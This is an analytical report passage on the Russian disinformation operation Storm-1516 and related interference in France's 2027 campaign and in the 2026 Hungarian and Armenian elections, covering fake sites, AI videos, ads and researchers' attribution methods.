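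In early August, Gabriel Attal, another former prime minister and Renaissance's candidate, said that Russia had targeted him too. Facta's *I tentativi di ingerenza della Russia sulle presidenziali francesi* (2026) attributes the fakes about him to Matryoshka, although coverage often groups his case with the other two. The fakes included false newspaper front pages, a false claim that he had Parkinson's disease and a fake video of insults projected onto the Panthéon in Paris. After the first debate between the main candidates, AI-made videos falsely showed Attal wearing an earpiece that fed him answers. Facta counted five attacks on him in just over a month.

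On 7 August, Attal filed a criminal complaint for foreign interference, according to RTL's *Porter atteinte à "la sincérité du scrutin présidentiel à venir"* (2026). Two weeks later, VIGINUM reported further operations against him, according to La Gazette France's *Présidentielle* (2026). On 25 August, the Russian foreign ministry responded by mocking candidates who, in its view, were using the "Russian threat" to campaign, according to Boursorama's *Présidentielle 2027* (2026).

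Laborde regards Philippe, Glucksmann and Attal as the candidates most committed to Europe and most opposed to Russia, and sees the choice of targets as evidence of what the Kremlin wants. The party most likely to benefit is the RN, whose leader, Marine Le Pen, was polling at 33 to 35 percent for the first round. The RN borrowed €9.4 million from a Russian bank in 2014 and repaid it in 2023. It has recently softened some foreign policy positions, but in February 2026 it voted against a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine.

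The argument is plausible, but it rests partly on another operation's work. Storm-1516 had targeted only Philippe and Glucksmann, who were both among Le Pen's strongest rivals in the polls. The operators could have picked them for their views on Ukraine, their chances of winning, or both. Attal was polling below 10 percent, so his views on Ukraine would explain his targeting better than his electoral strength would.

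The fake Ensemble site appeared 11 days before the first round of the 2024 election, whereas the false claims about Philippe began almost nine months before the 2027 presidential vote. Starting early gives the operators time to test stories on different candidates, though voters may forget the stories before they vote.

Storm-1516's overall output was also growing. Brillant put the total at more than 160 operations in late April, and VIGINUM had counted at least 205 by late July. That would mean up to 15 new operations a month, compared with about six a month over the previous year, though some may have been older cases that analysts attributed late. Bloomberg's separate count was already higher than VIGINUM's in April.

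In October the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said that about a hundred foreign digital operations had targeted the presidential election since the summer (David, 2026, *La présidentielle déjà ciblée par « une centaine d’opérations » numériques d’ingérences étrangères*). The figure covers every foreign actor, so it gives little indication of Storm-1516's share. The Senate was then examining a bill to strengthen the state's powers against interference, but senators thought it did not go far enough.

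Roche had described two gaps in the law at the April hearing. A judge can order fast action against false information during a national election, but not during a municipal one, so that tool was unavailable in the Bournazel case. Roche also called the penalties for spreading false news to influence a vote "ridiculous". Closing these gaps would help most against people and companies within reach of a French court, and would do little about operators in Moscow.

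### Naming an operation while the campaign is running

Exposing a covert operation can disrupt it, but may prevent investigators from tracing it back towards its source. Roche told the deputies that outside election periods his staff prefer to wait before publishing. During the municipal campaign, they warned parties and candidates first and then published quickly.

VIGINUM loses little by exposing Storm-1516's operations early. It already knows the group's infrastructure, distributors and habits, so investigators would probably learn little from letting another fake website run for a month. With a new group such as Rokh Solis, early publicity might have led the operators to delete the evidence that pointed to Israel.

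Publicity may also make platforms act. VIGINUM cannot order anyone to remove content, but it can report fake accounts to the platforms and fake sites to Afnic, the body that manages French web addresses. Roche said the platforms cooperated better than usual and thought the weekly bulletins had probably helped. The infrastructure behind the detected operations was soon disrupted. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the bulletins and how much to the private reports, which VIGINUM could have sent without publishing anything.

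*Contre les ingérences, pour un nouveau bouclier démocratique, français et européen !* (2026), a report by the French government's planning body, the Haut-Commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan, argues more broadly that the state should be able to alert citizens openly, both to protect the vote and to restore trust in democracy. An alert can also prepare people for a rumour that resurfaces. Before the 2017 election, outlets linked to Moscow spread the false claim that Macron had a secret bank account in the Bahamas, and Le Pen brought it up in the televised debate before the run-off. A fake with a few hundred views can become important if a candidate repeats it to millions of people.

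The main worry is that exposing a fake story brings it to people who would not otherwise have seen it. This seems to have happened in the summer of 2026. RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) reports that the false stories about Philippe, Glucksmann and Attal received wide media coverage although very few people had seen them directly. Antibot4Navalny, a group that tracks Russian operations, estimated that the fake news reports about Attal had a few hundred genuine views each. RTL's *Les ingérences russes s'invitent dans la campagne de 2027* (2026) reports that some people consider the publicity counterproductive.

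Dhiver's account of the operators' motives strengthens this worry. If they mainly want to be talked about, a national news story debunking the fake still partly serves their aim. But people who learn of the claim from such a story also learn that it is false, which is much better than first seeing it on a copy of Blast. Nobody has yet tested which effect was stronger in France.

Candidates as well as the government publicized the attacks. Glucksmann announced the attack on social media, and Attal discussed his own case on the radio, saying that Russia wanted to steal the election from the French, according to InternetUA's *Росія атакує суперників Ле Пен на майбутніх виборах президента Франції* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Lecornu said the authorities had told each targeted candidate immediately. Candidates who support Ukraine have an obvious reason to publicize such a warning,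 since an attack by Russia can make them look important. Unnamed security sources also gave journalists details about Philippe and Glucksmann.

At the April hearing, Sylvie Josserand, an opposition deputy from the RN, quoted a figure from a September 2025 VIGINUM report: false information makes up only 0.16 percent of the time people in France spend on media. She argued that the effect on elections had been exaggerated, though she also called VIGINUM an essential tool. Brillant replied that he did not remember the passage and that his service looks for covert foreign operations, most of which use true information in a misleading way.

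Josserand's figure is an average over the whole population, so it cannot rule out that a single well-timed story could do harm. It does suggest that a typical fake has little effect. That is a reason to give less publicity to fakes few people have seen, but not an argument against detecting them quietly.

Arnaud Le Gall of LFI complained that VIGINUM had named Russia in the Bournazel case but nobody in the cases involving his party, although press reports pointed to Israeli companies. He said attribution seemed easier when the suspect was a country hostile to France. François Piquemal, LFI's candidate in Toulouse and one of those targeted, asked in the Assemblée nationale when the government would publish its report on the interference.

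Roche answered that Storm-1516 was a known group and the other was new. VIGINUM's June report, which did point to Israel, makes this explanation credible. But the report came out almost three months after the vote, too late to help the party's candidates. A policy of naming culprits during a campaign therefore tends to expose familiar Russian groups first, even if officials treat every case alike.

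The authorities could reduce unwanted publicity by privately alerting the candidate and the platforms in every case, but holding back a prominent public statement until a story has started to spread beyond the operators' own accounts. They can already use Vigiscore to judge this. A short entry in a routine bulletin, without the fake's pictures or most striking details, would keep a public record and attract less attention than a press campaign. However, candidates and anonymous officials can still publicise a fake whenever it suits them.

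It also matters who decides when to announce an attack. Roche, a civil servant appointed by the cabinet, chaired the network for the municipal elections. The same arrangement in 2027 would leave that decision to a government appointee, even for attacks on candidates such as Attal, who leads the president's party. Roche raised the possibility of a more independent body, modelled on the commission that oversees presidential campaigns, and said in April that the question was still open.

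## Hungary's parliamentary election of April 2026

In the earlier elections, Storm-1516's operators attacked politicians who supported Ukraine, but in Hungary they tried to help Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. In power since 2010, Orbán had kept close ties to the Kremlin and used Hungary's veto to block EU decisions on aid to Ukraine, as Paternoster and Batista Cabanas note in *Impersonating Euronews* (2026). The Washington Post had also reported that his foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, regularly passed sensitive information from EU meetings to Moscow. Russia risked losing both the veto and this reported source of information if Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026.

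Vladimir Putin openly favored Orbán. In 2025 he praised him as a "leader who represents national interests," according to DW. In early March 2026 he met Szijjártó in Moscow and, as a friendly gesture, handed over two Ukrainian prisoners of war of Hungarian descent.

Orbán's challenger was Péter Magyar, a little-known insider in Orbán's party, Fidesz, until he broke with it in 2024. His former wife, Judit Varga, had been Orbán's justice minister. By January 2026 Magyar's party, Tisza, led Fidesz by 10 to 12 points, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

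### From the first fake to almost one a day

gnidaproject described Hungary as a new target for Storm-1516 in 2026. The first known fabrication appeared in late January, in the name of a nonexistent "European Centre for Investigative Journalism". It falsely accused Magyar of secretly moving $16.7 million for Zelensky. Telex's *Russian-backed smear campaign launched against Orbán critic Methodist pastor* (2026) describes the story as one about cash smuggled from Ukraine to London. In the version that Paternoster (2026) describes in *How a Russian propaganda unit is targeting Hungary’s elections*, the money was EU aid going to Ukraine, and Magyar had delivered it under cover of a visit to a bombed hospital. In early February the operators falsely accused him of embezzling another €40 million in EU aid.

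A false story about a pastor who opposed Orbán followed on 20 February. In March, gnidaproject recorded five more campaigns, two of which it considered only "likely" to be Storm-1516's work. One was a fabricated video from about 1 March that showed Magyar in church in soiled trousers, supposedly because of drug use. The other was an 11-minute "exposé" of Tisza on an obscure YouTube channel. This brought the total to at least eight fabrications by 28 March.

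Bloomberg's count, which runs to late April, was much higher. It included several dozen stories about Hungary, according to Meduza, and new Storm-1516 material appeared almost daily in late March and early April. The later cut-off explains only part of the difference. Even one new story about Hungary every day from 29 March to 12 April would have brought gnidaproject's total to only 23.

The rest of the difference probably comes from how the two groups counted. gnidaproject lists each campaign once and names the fake site or video behind it, whereas Bloomberg collected stories that shared the operation's typical features. Bloomberg's "items" may also include several videos of one story. Both counts rose steeply in a quarter when the operation's total output doubled. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also found six new Storm-1516 sites about the Hungarian opposition, all registered within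 two weeks. Its *Russian information operations target Hungarian election* (2026) covers part of this finding.

### Facebook ads for older voters

The operators reached Hungarians with a false story about Gábor Iványi, a Methodist pastor and fierce critic of Orbán whom few people outside Hungary would know. On 18 February somebody registered oknyomozoriport.hu and filled it with AI-written articles, some backdated as far as 2024. Two days later the site carried an article that falsely accused Iványi of abusing former pupils and called him Magyar's "spiritual leader". Telex noticed that the article introduced Iványi as a man born in Hungary, a detail that a Hungarian writing for other Hungarians would have no reason to include.

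The first post on X, from an account that mostly shares Fidesz propaganda, got a few hundred views. On 21 February, 17 English-language Nigerian accounts posted the story within a few hours. Murray, Linvill and Warren also found commercial marketing accounts with links to Africa in the Hungarian campaign, along with influencers who had probably been paid (*Hungary for more?*, 2026). Such accounts can make a story look popular, but hardly any of their followers can vote in Hungary.

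Two Facebook ads did reach voters, with audiences of 35,000 and 90,000 people, mostly over 55, within 24 hours. The page that ran them had begun the previous summer as a car repair shop called "Nvghsdv". Most of its 4,800 followers were clearly fake, but the few thousand reactions to the ads came from real Hungarian users.

The operators advertised at least two more stories. On 19 March they falsely accused Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a Tisza politician, of helping Ukraine recruit Hungarians to fight. The ads for that story and the one about Iványi reached around 100,000 people, according to *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a European Digital Media Observatory brief based on the work of the Hungarian fact-checkers at Lakmusz. It is unclear whether that figure is for each story or for both together. Neither story appeared in mainstream media.

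In April, two ads falsely claimed that Magyar would bring back conscription. They reached more than 20,000 people, most of them over 50, through the page of a supposed beauty salon that Paternoster could not find in Hungary. Tisza's manifesto expressly ruled out conscription.

Fidesz had been spreading the same claim for months. Ruszin-Szendi had said that circumstances did not call for compulsory service, but in October the party's youth wing cut the beginning off his sentence so that he seemed to demand it. A government pamphlet for pensioners repeated the misquotation. Paternoster found no evidence that Fidesz was behind the Facebook ads. The operators didn't need the party's help to copy a claim it had already made familiar.

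### The fake Euronews report

Around 23 March, the operators released a video and an article under the name of the broadcaster Euronews. Both falsely claimed that Magyar had called Donald Trump a "senile grandpa" at a rally and promised to undo Hungary's agreements with the United States. The article appeared under a real journalist's byline on a copy of the Euronews website that has since gone offline.

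Euronews' own fact-checkers found that anonymous accounts had posted the video in quick succession with similar captions. X's location tool placed the accounts in the United States and Africa. Some copies had thousands of views, very few by the operation's standards.

Trump's supporters abroad were a likely audience. After Vice President JD Vance visited Hungary and endorsed Orbán, the operators released a fake Sky News report in English, which falsely said that Magyar had withdrawn from the election. The report might lead American readers to think Orbán had already won, though it was unlikely to keep Hungarian voters at home. On 28 March another story falsely linked Tisza's vice-president, Ágnes Forsthoffer, to Jeffrey Epstein, whose name attracts attention abroad as well as in Hungary.

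The Gnida Project told Euronews that the operators had begun building separate fake sites for Hungarian and foreign readers of the same story, which it called "a tactical shift". The operators had already used sites in two languages in Moldova. The project also thought local contractors were probably involved, because most of the Hungarian videos had the same unusual vertical format.

Storm-1516's distributors also promoted an article about a "secret pact" between Tisza and the EU, written by "Istvan Toth", supposedly a Hungarian freelance journalist. gnidaproject found nothing by Toth from before 2026 and thinks the identity is probably fake. The articles did not impress readers, one of whom commented that "the corrupt Goulash-Putin" would soon be history.

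### The memoir that Judit Varga never wrote

On 6 April, six days before the vote, somebody registered magyarhirek24.com. The same day, the site published a false story that Varga had written a memoir, *16 Years with the Monster*, accusing Magyar of alcoholism, indecent behaviour at home and killing a puppy in a microwave oven. By 8 April, a Hungarian video with English subtitles was spreading the story on X.

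Varga had never written such a book. Lead Stories' *NO Book By Hungarian Opposition Leader Péter Magyar's Ex-Wife Accused Him* (2026) reports that a search for the title found only social media pages repeating the claim. A large Hungarian online bookseller did not stock it. The contact page of the site carrying the claim contained the opening narration of the American crime series *Law & Order* instead of an address.

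Demagog, a Polish fact-checking site, matched the techniques to Storm-1516. The story closely follows the operation's template, with a new "news" site, a document nobody can find and a video ready for foreign viewers. Similar techniques are weaker evidence than shared servers or accounts, but the operators were releasing other stories about Magyar that same week, which makes Storm-1516 the most likely source.

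Varga publicly denied having written the book. On 14 April, two days after the election, Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of Poland's opposition party Law and Justice and a longstanding ally of Orbán, nevertheless told reporters in Warsaw that Magyar had "cooked a puppy". About four hours later, according to Notes from Poland (2026), a party spokesman admitted that the claim was untrue and said Kaczyński had relied on information "circulated by the media". Polskie Radio (2026) reported that a Polish member of the European Parliament asked the ethics committee in Warsaw to examine the remarks.

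Kaczyński gave the story its most prominent endorsement in another country, after the election it was meant to influence. By then, almost everyone who heard it from him could also read reports that it was false.

### Other Russian plans and Fidesz's own videos

Much of the alarm about Russian interference in Hungary concerned operations other than Storm-1516. On 6 March VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported that Sergei Kiriyenko, Putin's first deputy chief of staff, was overseeing a plan to place social media specialists in Budapest. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary Votes. Moscow Decides?* reports that Western intelligence agencies identified three people working for the GRU who had arrived under diplomatic cover. Western officials believe the GRU also backs Storm-1516, but no public evidence links this team to the fake websites.

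The Financial Times reported on 11 March that the Kremlin had approved a separate plan by the Social Design Agency to spread pro-Orbán memes and videos disguised as posts by ordinary Hungarians. gnidaproject knew of no sign that the agency had carried out the plan. The Washington Post described a proposal by Russia's foreign intelligence service to stage an assassination attempt on Orbán.

Matryoshka was also active. According to Euronews, it made a fake Le Monde report claiming that a Ukrainian artist was poisoning Hungarian dogs. The Matryoshka posts that researchers found were all in English and got little attention in Hungary. Suspicious email accounts sent many of them to Lakmusz, perhaps in the hope that a debunking would give the posts an audience.

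Lee and Roache found that 34 anonymous TikTok accounts used hundreds of AI-generated videos to praise Orbán and attack Magyar (*Influence Campaign on TikTok Uses AI Videos to Boost Hungary's Orbán*, 2026). gnidaproject lists that network separately from Storm-1516's campaigns.

Magyar Nemzet's *Egymásnak is ellentmondtak az orosz beavatkozásról szóló állítások* (2026) argued after the election that reports of Russian interference had contradicted each other and that none of the predicted attacks had happened. The newspaper supports Fidesz, but it has a point about the more dramatic claims, which relied on unnamed intelligence sources. Plans that were never carried out are also hard to check. The objection doesn't apply to Storm-1516's websites and ads, which Hungarian journalists could examine themselves.

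Fidesz and its allies reached far more Hungarians with their own material than Storm-1516 did. In January, the party's Budapest branch posted an AI-generated video of a Hungarian soldier's execution while his daughter waited for him at home. The National Resistance Movement, a group close to Fidesz, made an AI video in which Ursula von der Leyen calls Magyar and orders him to send money to Ukraine. Orbán's Facebook page also posted it. The group's AI videos drew millions of views.

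Lakmusz thought most viewers would recognise these scenes as AI-generated, though they could still have a strong emotional effect. Some AI videos were more deceptive. In October, for example, Orbán's campaign director, Balázs Orbán, posted a realistic one in which Magyar appeared to describe a pension policy in words he had never used. Lakmusz found much less AI material on the opposition side, mainly a media outlet's series of videos repeating a small party's demand to end postal voting for Hungarians abroad.

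### The response

The German and French governments helped to expose Storm-1516 during or soon after the campaign. In Hungary, the operation favoured the government. According to RBC-Ukraine, both the Hungarian government and Russia dismissed the reports about Russian agents as fake. The Gnida Project, Lakmusz, Telex and other journalists therefore did most of the work of exposing the fabrications.

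Magyar warned voters about manipulation before they encountered it, instead of waiting to answer each false story. *How Péter Magyar Counters Russian Election Fixers* (Soltész, 2026) calls this "pre-bunking". He demanded the expulsion of the alleged Russian agents and a meeting of parliament's national security committee. On 15 March he had a crowd of hundreds of thousands in Budapest chant "Russians go home", a slogan from the 1956 revolution.

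EDMO reports that Iványi rejected the accusations and filed a criminal complaint. According to Daily News Hungary's *Orbán campaigns with AI video*, Magyar announced legal action over the von der Leyen video and asked supporters to report Orbán's post to Meta, Facebook's owner.

Meta banned political ads in the EU in October 2025 in response to new EU rules, and political advertising in Hungary fell. But the company usually stopped prohibited ads only after they had run, sometimes after millions of people had seen them, and it let the same advertisers try again. Lakmusz counted 132 ads by "Not our war", a page that shared a slogan with Fidesz's youth wing. EDMO reported that Meta removed 18 of them, for violent images rather than political content. Such enforcement was unlikely to stop an advertiser posing as a beauty salon and running two ads.

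X banned the account Johnny Midnight, the most prolific spreader of Storm-1516's stories, after Bloomberg asked about it, but restored it a week later without explanation.

The EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan in December 2025, before the first Hungarian fabrication. On 16 March 2026 it also sanctioned Adrien Bocquet, who had taken part in some of the operation's campaigns. Three days later the operators released two new stories about Tisza, so the sanctions did not noticeably slow them.

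### What Orbán's defeat can show

Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, enough to change the constitution. Fidesz and its ally KDNP won 38.6 percent and 52 seats. Political Capital (2026), a Budapest research institute, put turnout at a record 79.56 percent.

Storm-1516's fabrications were not enough to keep Orbán's government in power when it was so far behind, though he might have lost by even more without them. The Moscow Times reported that the polling average in mid-March was about 48 percent for Tisza and 39 percent for Fidesz, and that the gap had lasted since the previous summer. Fidesz finished almost exactly where the polls had put it, and Tisza did better than its polling. If the fabrications had caused a large swing, Fidesz should have finished above its polling, but a shift of a point or two would be too small to detect.

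Fidesz's 2.4 million votes imply a total of about 6.2 million, so Tisza led by roughly 900,000. About 450,000 people would have had to switch from Tisza to Fidesz to tie the vote. The known ads for the Iványi, recruitment and conscription stories reached at most about 250,000 people, assuming nobody saw more than one. Even if all of them had switched, Tisza would still have come first. Other Hungarians saw the stories in unpaid posts, but much of that material was in English.

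The operation's effect is also hard to isolate in Hungary because Fidesz was telling voters many of the same things on a much larger scale. Political Capital concluded that anti-Ukrainian messages still mobilised Fidesz's supporters but persuaded no one else. A few fake websites were unlikely to win over Tisza voters with claims about war and Ukraine if Fidesz's own campaign could not.

Russian interference may even have hurt Orbán. According to Political Capital, warnings about the interference and reports of his government's contacts with Moscow helped Tisza present Fidesz's Russia policy as dependence on Russia and a threat to Hungarian sovereignty. But most of that news was about Szijjártó, Putin and the alleged agents, so Storm-1516 can have contributed only a little to any backlash.

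Election results are a poor measure of the operation's effectiveness. Trump won in 2024 and Orbán lost in 2026, but the evidence does not show whether the operation's methods work. As in Moldova, some of the material was also aimed at audiences abroad. The fake Euronews report could have damaged Magyar's standing with Trump's supporters without changing any votes in Hungary.

Botond Feledy, a Hungarian foreign policy analyst, told Lakmusz before the vote that people overestimate disinformation's effect on a single election and underestimate its effect on a society over years. In his view, it divides people and spreads conspiracy theories, which eventually helps the parties Russia supports. His argument is plausible, but it makes the operation hard to call a failure, because its defenders in Moscow could say after any defeat that the benefits will come later. Surveys of the same Hungarians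 over several years could test this, though it would be hard to separate the effects of Storm-1516's few months of work from those of 16 years of messages from Fidesz.

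## Armenia's parliamentary election of June 2026

gnidaproject recorded no new Storm-1516 stories about Hungary after Péter Magyar's victory there. By then the operators had been attacking another government for a year. Armenia, a former Soviet republic of about three million people, was to elect a new parliament on 7 June 2026. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan was moving the country away from Russia and towards the EU, as Maia Sandu had done in Moldova.

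Pashinyan came to power in 2018 after mass protests. At the time, Armenia relied on Russia for its security through a military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO). But Russia did not help when Azerbaijan took the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh between 2020 and 2023, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. Pashinyan froze Armenia's participation in the CSTO in February 2024 and later called the shift "irreversible", according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia*. In March 2025 parliament passed a law that began the process of joining the EU, and that August Armenia and Azerbaijan reached a peace agreement in Washington.

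Opponents accused Pashinyan of giving in to Azerbaijan and its ally Turkey. Former president Robert Kocharyan, who led the Armenia Alliance, campaigned with the slogan "Less Russia means more Turkey", as Marinier and Châtelet (2026) note in *Noise Without Effect*, a study for the research company CheckFirst. Pashinyan's other main rival was Samvel Karapetyan, the detained businessman behind the pro-Russian party Strong Armenia. Pashinyan had also clashed publicly with Garegin II, the head of the Armenian Apostolic Church.

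Caucasian Knot's *A wave of Russian fake news has swept Armenia's information space* describes the vote as effectively a referendum on the government and its foreign policy. On 9 May Vladimir Putin compared Armenia with Ukraine, saying that Ukraine's troubles had started with its attempt to join the EU.

### What the operators invented

The operators began in April 2025 with a video that falsely accused Pashinyan of sexual abuse, according to *All operations on Armenia*, Bodnar and N.'s 2026 study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). On 2 May, londontimes.live, which poses as a local news outlet, published a false R-FBI story about Western drug companies testing toxic steroids on Armenian women, children and disabled people. The story spread in at least seven languages, according to DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors push multilingual biolab hoax targeting Armenia* (2025).

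Many later stories claimed that Pashinyan was selling Armenia to its neighbours. gnidaproject lists false claims that he had given Turkey the Aras river's water for 99 years and was selling Turkey Armenian gold below market price. In May 2026 the operators falsely reported that he had agreed to a Turkish military base run by Azerbaijanis.

Some of these stories built on real events. Armenia had removed Mount Ararat, a national symbol that lies in Turkey, from its border stamps. In December 2025 the operators falsely claimed that the country would also remove the mountain from its banknotes and coat of arms.

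Other fabrications presented Pashinyan as an enemy of Christianity. They claimed that he had burned crosses and refused to allow a statue of Jesus, and that he planned to lead a pride parade and wanted schools to teach the basics of Islam. R-FBI also falsely accused him of preparing to kill Garegin II and seize the Church.

R-FBI's witness for that story was a priest called "Gevorg Khachatryan", who said the authorities had kidnapped and tortured him. The priest does not exist. CivilNet, an Armenian news outlet, concluded that somebody had used AI to alter the face in the video. gnidaproject then used Amazon's face-comparison software and found the priest's face practically identical to that of "Aziz Yerganian", a fake journalist whose name had appeared in the Turkish newspaper Aydınlık. The operators may have based both on one real person, or put Yerganian's face on whoever played the priest.

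The operators falsely accused Pashinyan's wife, Anna Hakobyan, of stealing from a fund for children with cancer and of having an affair with a Turkish actor. They also falsely claimed that Pashinyan owned mansions in Canada and France, much as they had invented stories about Zelensky owning villas.

In the final weeks the stories dealt more directly with the election. On 16 May the operators falsely claimed that Pashinyan was financing his campaign with money from the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc, and planned to cut pensions. On 22 May they claimed that the election commission could change the results with "Curtain", a program that does not exist. A fake BBC report then claimed that France had sent 800 Foreign Legion soldiers to protect Pashinyan. On 28 May another false story claimed that Armenia would accept up to 250,000 Muslim refugees in return for EU candidate status.

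### A false nuclear-waste story, day by day

DFRLab's *How a forged France 24 report fueled a radioactive lie* (2025) traces the preparations for one early campaign back to 16 June 2025, when somebody registered courrierfrance24.fr, a name that suggests a section of the broadcaster France 24. The site gave the Paris address of a co-working business and a company number that matched no French company. Its "team" page used the names and photographs of real journalists. One of them, Clément Garin, found hundreds of articles published under his name.

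The operators also needed someone to react to the story. Green Armenia, a real environmental group, had lost control of the address greenarmenia.org in 2021 and moved to a new one. On 18 and 19 June 2025 the old address changed servers several times, and on 23 June somebody modified almost all the articles on the site. Some were dated as far back as April 2024, which gave the site a false history.

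On 25 June courrierfrance24.fr published its story, which falsely claimed that Orano, France's state-owned nuclear company, was storing depleted uranium in an Armenian national park, and that Hakobyan's foundation had received a suspicious €1.6 million donation from a French company. The fake Green Armenia condemned the supposed deal and called for protests. Many accounts on X then cited the environmental group as the original source.

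A French-language X account posted the article on 26 June, and the post got a million views. The next day DFRLab counted 441 posts. All but 25 of the 645 posts it had collected by 30 June were reposts. Accounts with Azerbaijani or Turkish names also repeated the claim in replies to French politicians, ten of them within the same minute under one minister's post. DFRLab could not establish who ran those accounts.

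The story received its most official attention in Azerbaijan, where a coalition of environmental groups called the waste a new form of ecological warfare and Azertac, the state news agency, reported the claim in three languages. In Armenia, the news site Mediamax mistook courrierfrance24.fr for France 24, published the story and later apologised. Pashinyan, Armenia's environment ministry, Orano and France 24 all denied the story.

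Hardly anyone visited the original site, which had 71 visits in July and 83 in August by one estimate. Although both months came after the story's peak, the low traffic is consistent with a site that existed mainly for other people to cite.

In 2025, DFRLab said only that the methods resembled Storm-1516's. In July 2026, it included courrierfrance24.fr in a group of sites associated with the operation. Bodnar and N. also attribute the story to Storm-1516.

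### Real newspapers as a first stop

Storm-1516 sometimes spread its claims through real news outlets instead of fake ones. In *How a Turkish Propagandist Powers a Russian Campaign Targeting Armenia's Elections*, Lee (2026) counted 43 Storm-1516 claims about Armenia for NewsGuard. Okay Deprem, a Turkish citizen who calls himself a freelance journalist, originated 17 of them. Nearly all of the articles making those 17 claims first appeared in real Turkish outlets, including OdaTV, one of the country's ten most-read news sites.

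In June 2025, Deprem falsely reported in OdaTV that Hakobyan had spent more than €101,000 on four days in a Turkish hotel. Hakobyan said she had been in Armenia at the time, and the hotel invoice appears to be forged. The story appeared on 40 Turkish, 19 Russian-language and three Armenian-language news sites. Many of the Turkish versions contained the same stray Cyrillic letter, which suggests that the sites copied the text from one another or from a common source.

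Deprem also placed two false stories with CGTN Türk, the Turkish service of China's state broadcaster. Bodnar and N. describe this as the first time a Chinese state outlet had laundered Storm-1516's content. CGTN Türk soon removed both articles.

Deprem did not answer NewsGuard's questions, and Lee knew of no evidence of a formal relationship with the Kremlin. The outlets share a nationalist and anti-Western outlook and may simply have liked the stories. A real newspaper helps the operators because posts on X can cite "Turkish media reports".

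### How researchers tied the campaigns together

The July 2026 investigation by DFRLab and CivilNet is the most detailed technical study. The researchers collected more than 1,650 original X posts from June 2025 to June 2026 about 45 campaigns attributed to Storm-1516, and mapped which accounts repeatedly appeared together. One account, DangerousThinkg, took part in 26 of the campaigns. It had published about 325 posts a day since May 2023, and almost 94 percent of its 2026 posts were reposts.

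To find accounts working from the same script, the researchers compared the wording of posts within each campaign. They gave every word, and every pair of neighbouring words, a weight:

w = tf × log(N / n)

Here tf is how often the term occurs in a post, N is the number of posts and n is the number that contain the term. An unusual phrase gets a high weight, while a name that appears in every post gets a weight of zero, because log 1 = 0. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of posts and treated anything above 0.75 as a sign of coordination. The measure runs from 0 for no shared terms to 1 for identical posts. Six accounts each posted near-identical messages in eight to twelve campaigns.

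DFRLab acknowledges two weaknesses in the method. About a tenth of the messages were machine-translated, which makes different wordings look more alike, and people writing about the same event naturally use the same words. The selection of campaigns may be a third weakness. If earlier researchers attributed some campaigns to Storm-1516 because of the accounts that shared them, those accounts recur partly because of how the campaigns were selected.

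The researchers ranked clues linking the websites by how hard they are to explain as coincidence. They counted a shared tracking account, author account or email address as strong evidence, and a shared server address, page design or image as supporting evidence. They did not treat a shared hosting company alone as enough to link two sites.

The first group consisted of a dozen sites, most of them made for a particular campaign. None shared a tracking account, but similar underlying page structures linked ten of them. armeniadaily.am scored 88 out of 100 for similarity to torontojournal.ca, a fake Canadian newspaper that had targeted another country. Unrelated sites usually score below 50. Three sites also had Russian words within fluent Armenian sentences, sometimes with Armenian endings. Automatic translation from Russian would explain this better than human error.

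Another 18 sites came from a list of 56 Armenian-language sites that Marinier and Châtelet had attributed to Storm-1516. All 18 gave their images short random names, such as "nTCCV1Y.jpg", made from the same restricted set of characters. DFRLab did not find this pattern on any of 43 other Armenian news sites. On 13 May 2026, the same image appeared on 15 of the sites within 45 minutes, and from that day none of them used the old naming pattern. The image illustrated an R-FBI article that falsely accused Pashinyan of "economic terrorism".

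This is very good evidence that one publishing system supplied the 18 sites, but, as DFRLab points out, it does not identify the people running the system. The link to Storm-1516 is based on the false stories, the accounts that promoted them and earlier attributions. DFRLab found no meaningful connection when it applied the same tests to the Turkish outlets, so this kind of tracing works only on sites the operators control.

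Marinier and Châtelet collected 37,370 articles from the 56 sites, and about 95 percent were duplicates. One article appeared 837 times. Some pages included leftover AI output, such as a message that the model was waiting for a text to rephrase. Nine sites published a total of 109 copies of the model's refusal to rewrite something that was "not a journalistic article."

Four of the network's server addresses also hosted fake French news sites. Marinier and Châtelet found 17 such sites, which became active in March 2026, during France's municipal campaign. VIGINUM had publicly attributed only the copy of Pierre-Yves Bournazel's website to Storm-1516 in that campaign, so the operators' French effort was probably broader than it first appeared.

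### English on X, Armenian on Facebook

DFRLab measured reach for 15 of the 45 campaigns. The 475 X posts from those 15 campaigns had 149.5 million views, or about 50 for every person in Armenia, and 175,781 interactions, or one for every 850 views. The most viewed story, a false claim that Armenia would hand over territory, had 24 million views. The false story that Hakobyan had an affair had seven million views but drew the most interactions, 27,258.

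Ninety-one percent of the posts were in English, and Armenian appeared in only two of the 15 campaigns. More than half of the posts with an identifiable country came from the United States. DFRLab concludes that the operators mainly wanted to influence how the outside world saw Armenia.

That fits the posts on X, but the operators also tried to reach people in Armenia. They built dozens of Armenian-language sites and, as in Hungary, bought Facebook ads that led to them. An ad for one false story about Pashinyan and Emmanuel Macron received close to 500 comments, and one for the "Curtain" story received more than 100. No view counts are available for the ads, so it is impossible to say which audience was larger or mattered more to the operators.

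The Armenian diaspora connects the two audiences. GlobalHye, a US diaspora group, reposted on Instagram a false story that Pashinyan had sold Armenian public television to a Turkish company. The group was urging Armenians to vote for Kocharyan, so it had its own reasons to share the story.

DFRLab thinks, with moderate confidence, that the operators paid some of the accounts on X. At least seven belonged to the network of commercial marketing accounts that Clemson's researchers had found in the Hungarian campaign. A screenshot from May appears to show someone offering a French user €100 to post a video about Pashinyan, but nobody has confirmed that the screenshot is genuine.

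### Was Armenia the main target?

Bodnar and N. counted more than 30 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia between April 2025 and April 2026, more than against any other country. Lee included May in the count and found 43 false claims about Armenia and 37 about Ukraine.

The counts for Armenia agree fairly well, given their different end dates. Bloomberg had found more than 25 fabrications by late April. gnidaproject lists ten more in May, which would bring Bloomberg's total to at least 36 and ISD's to at least 41. DFRLab's count of 45 campaigns extends into June.

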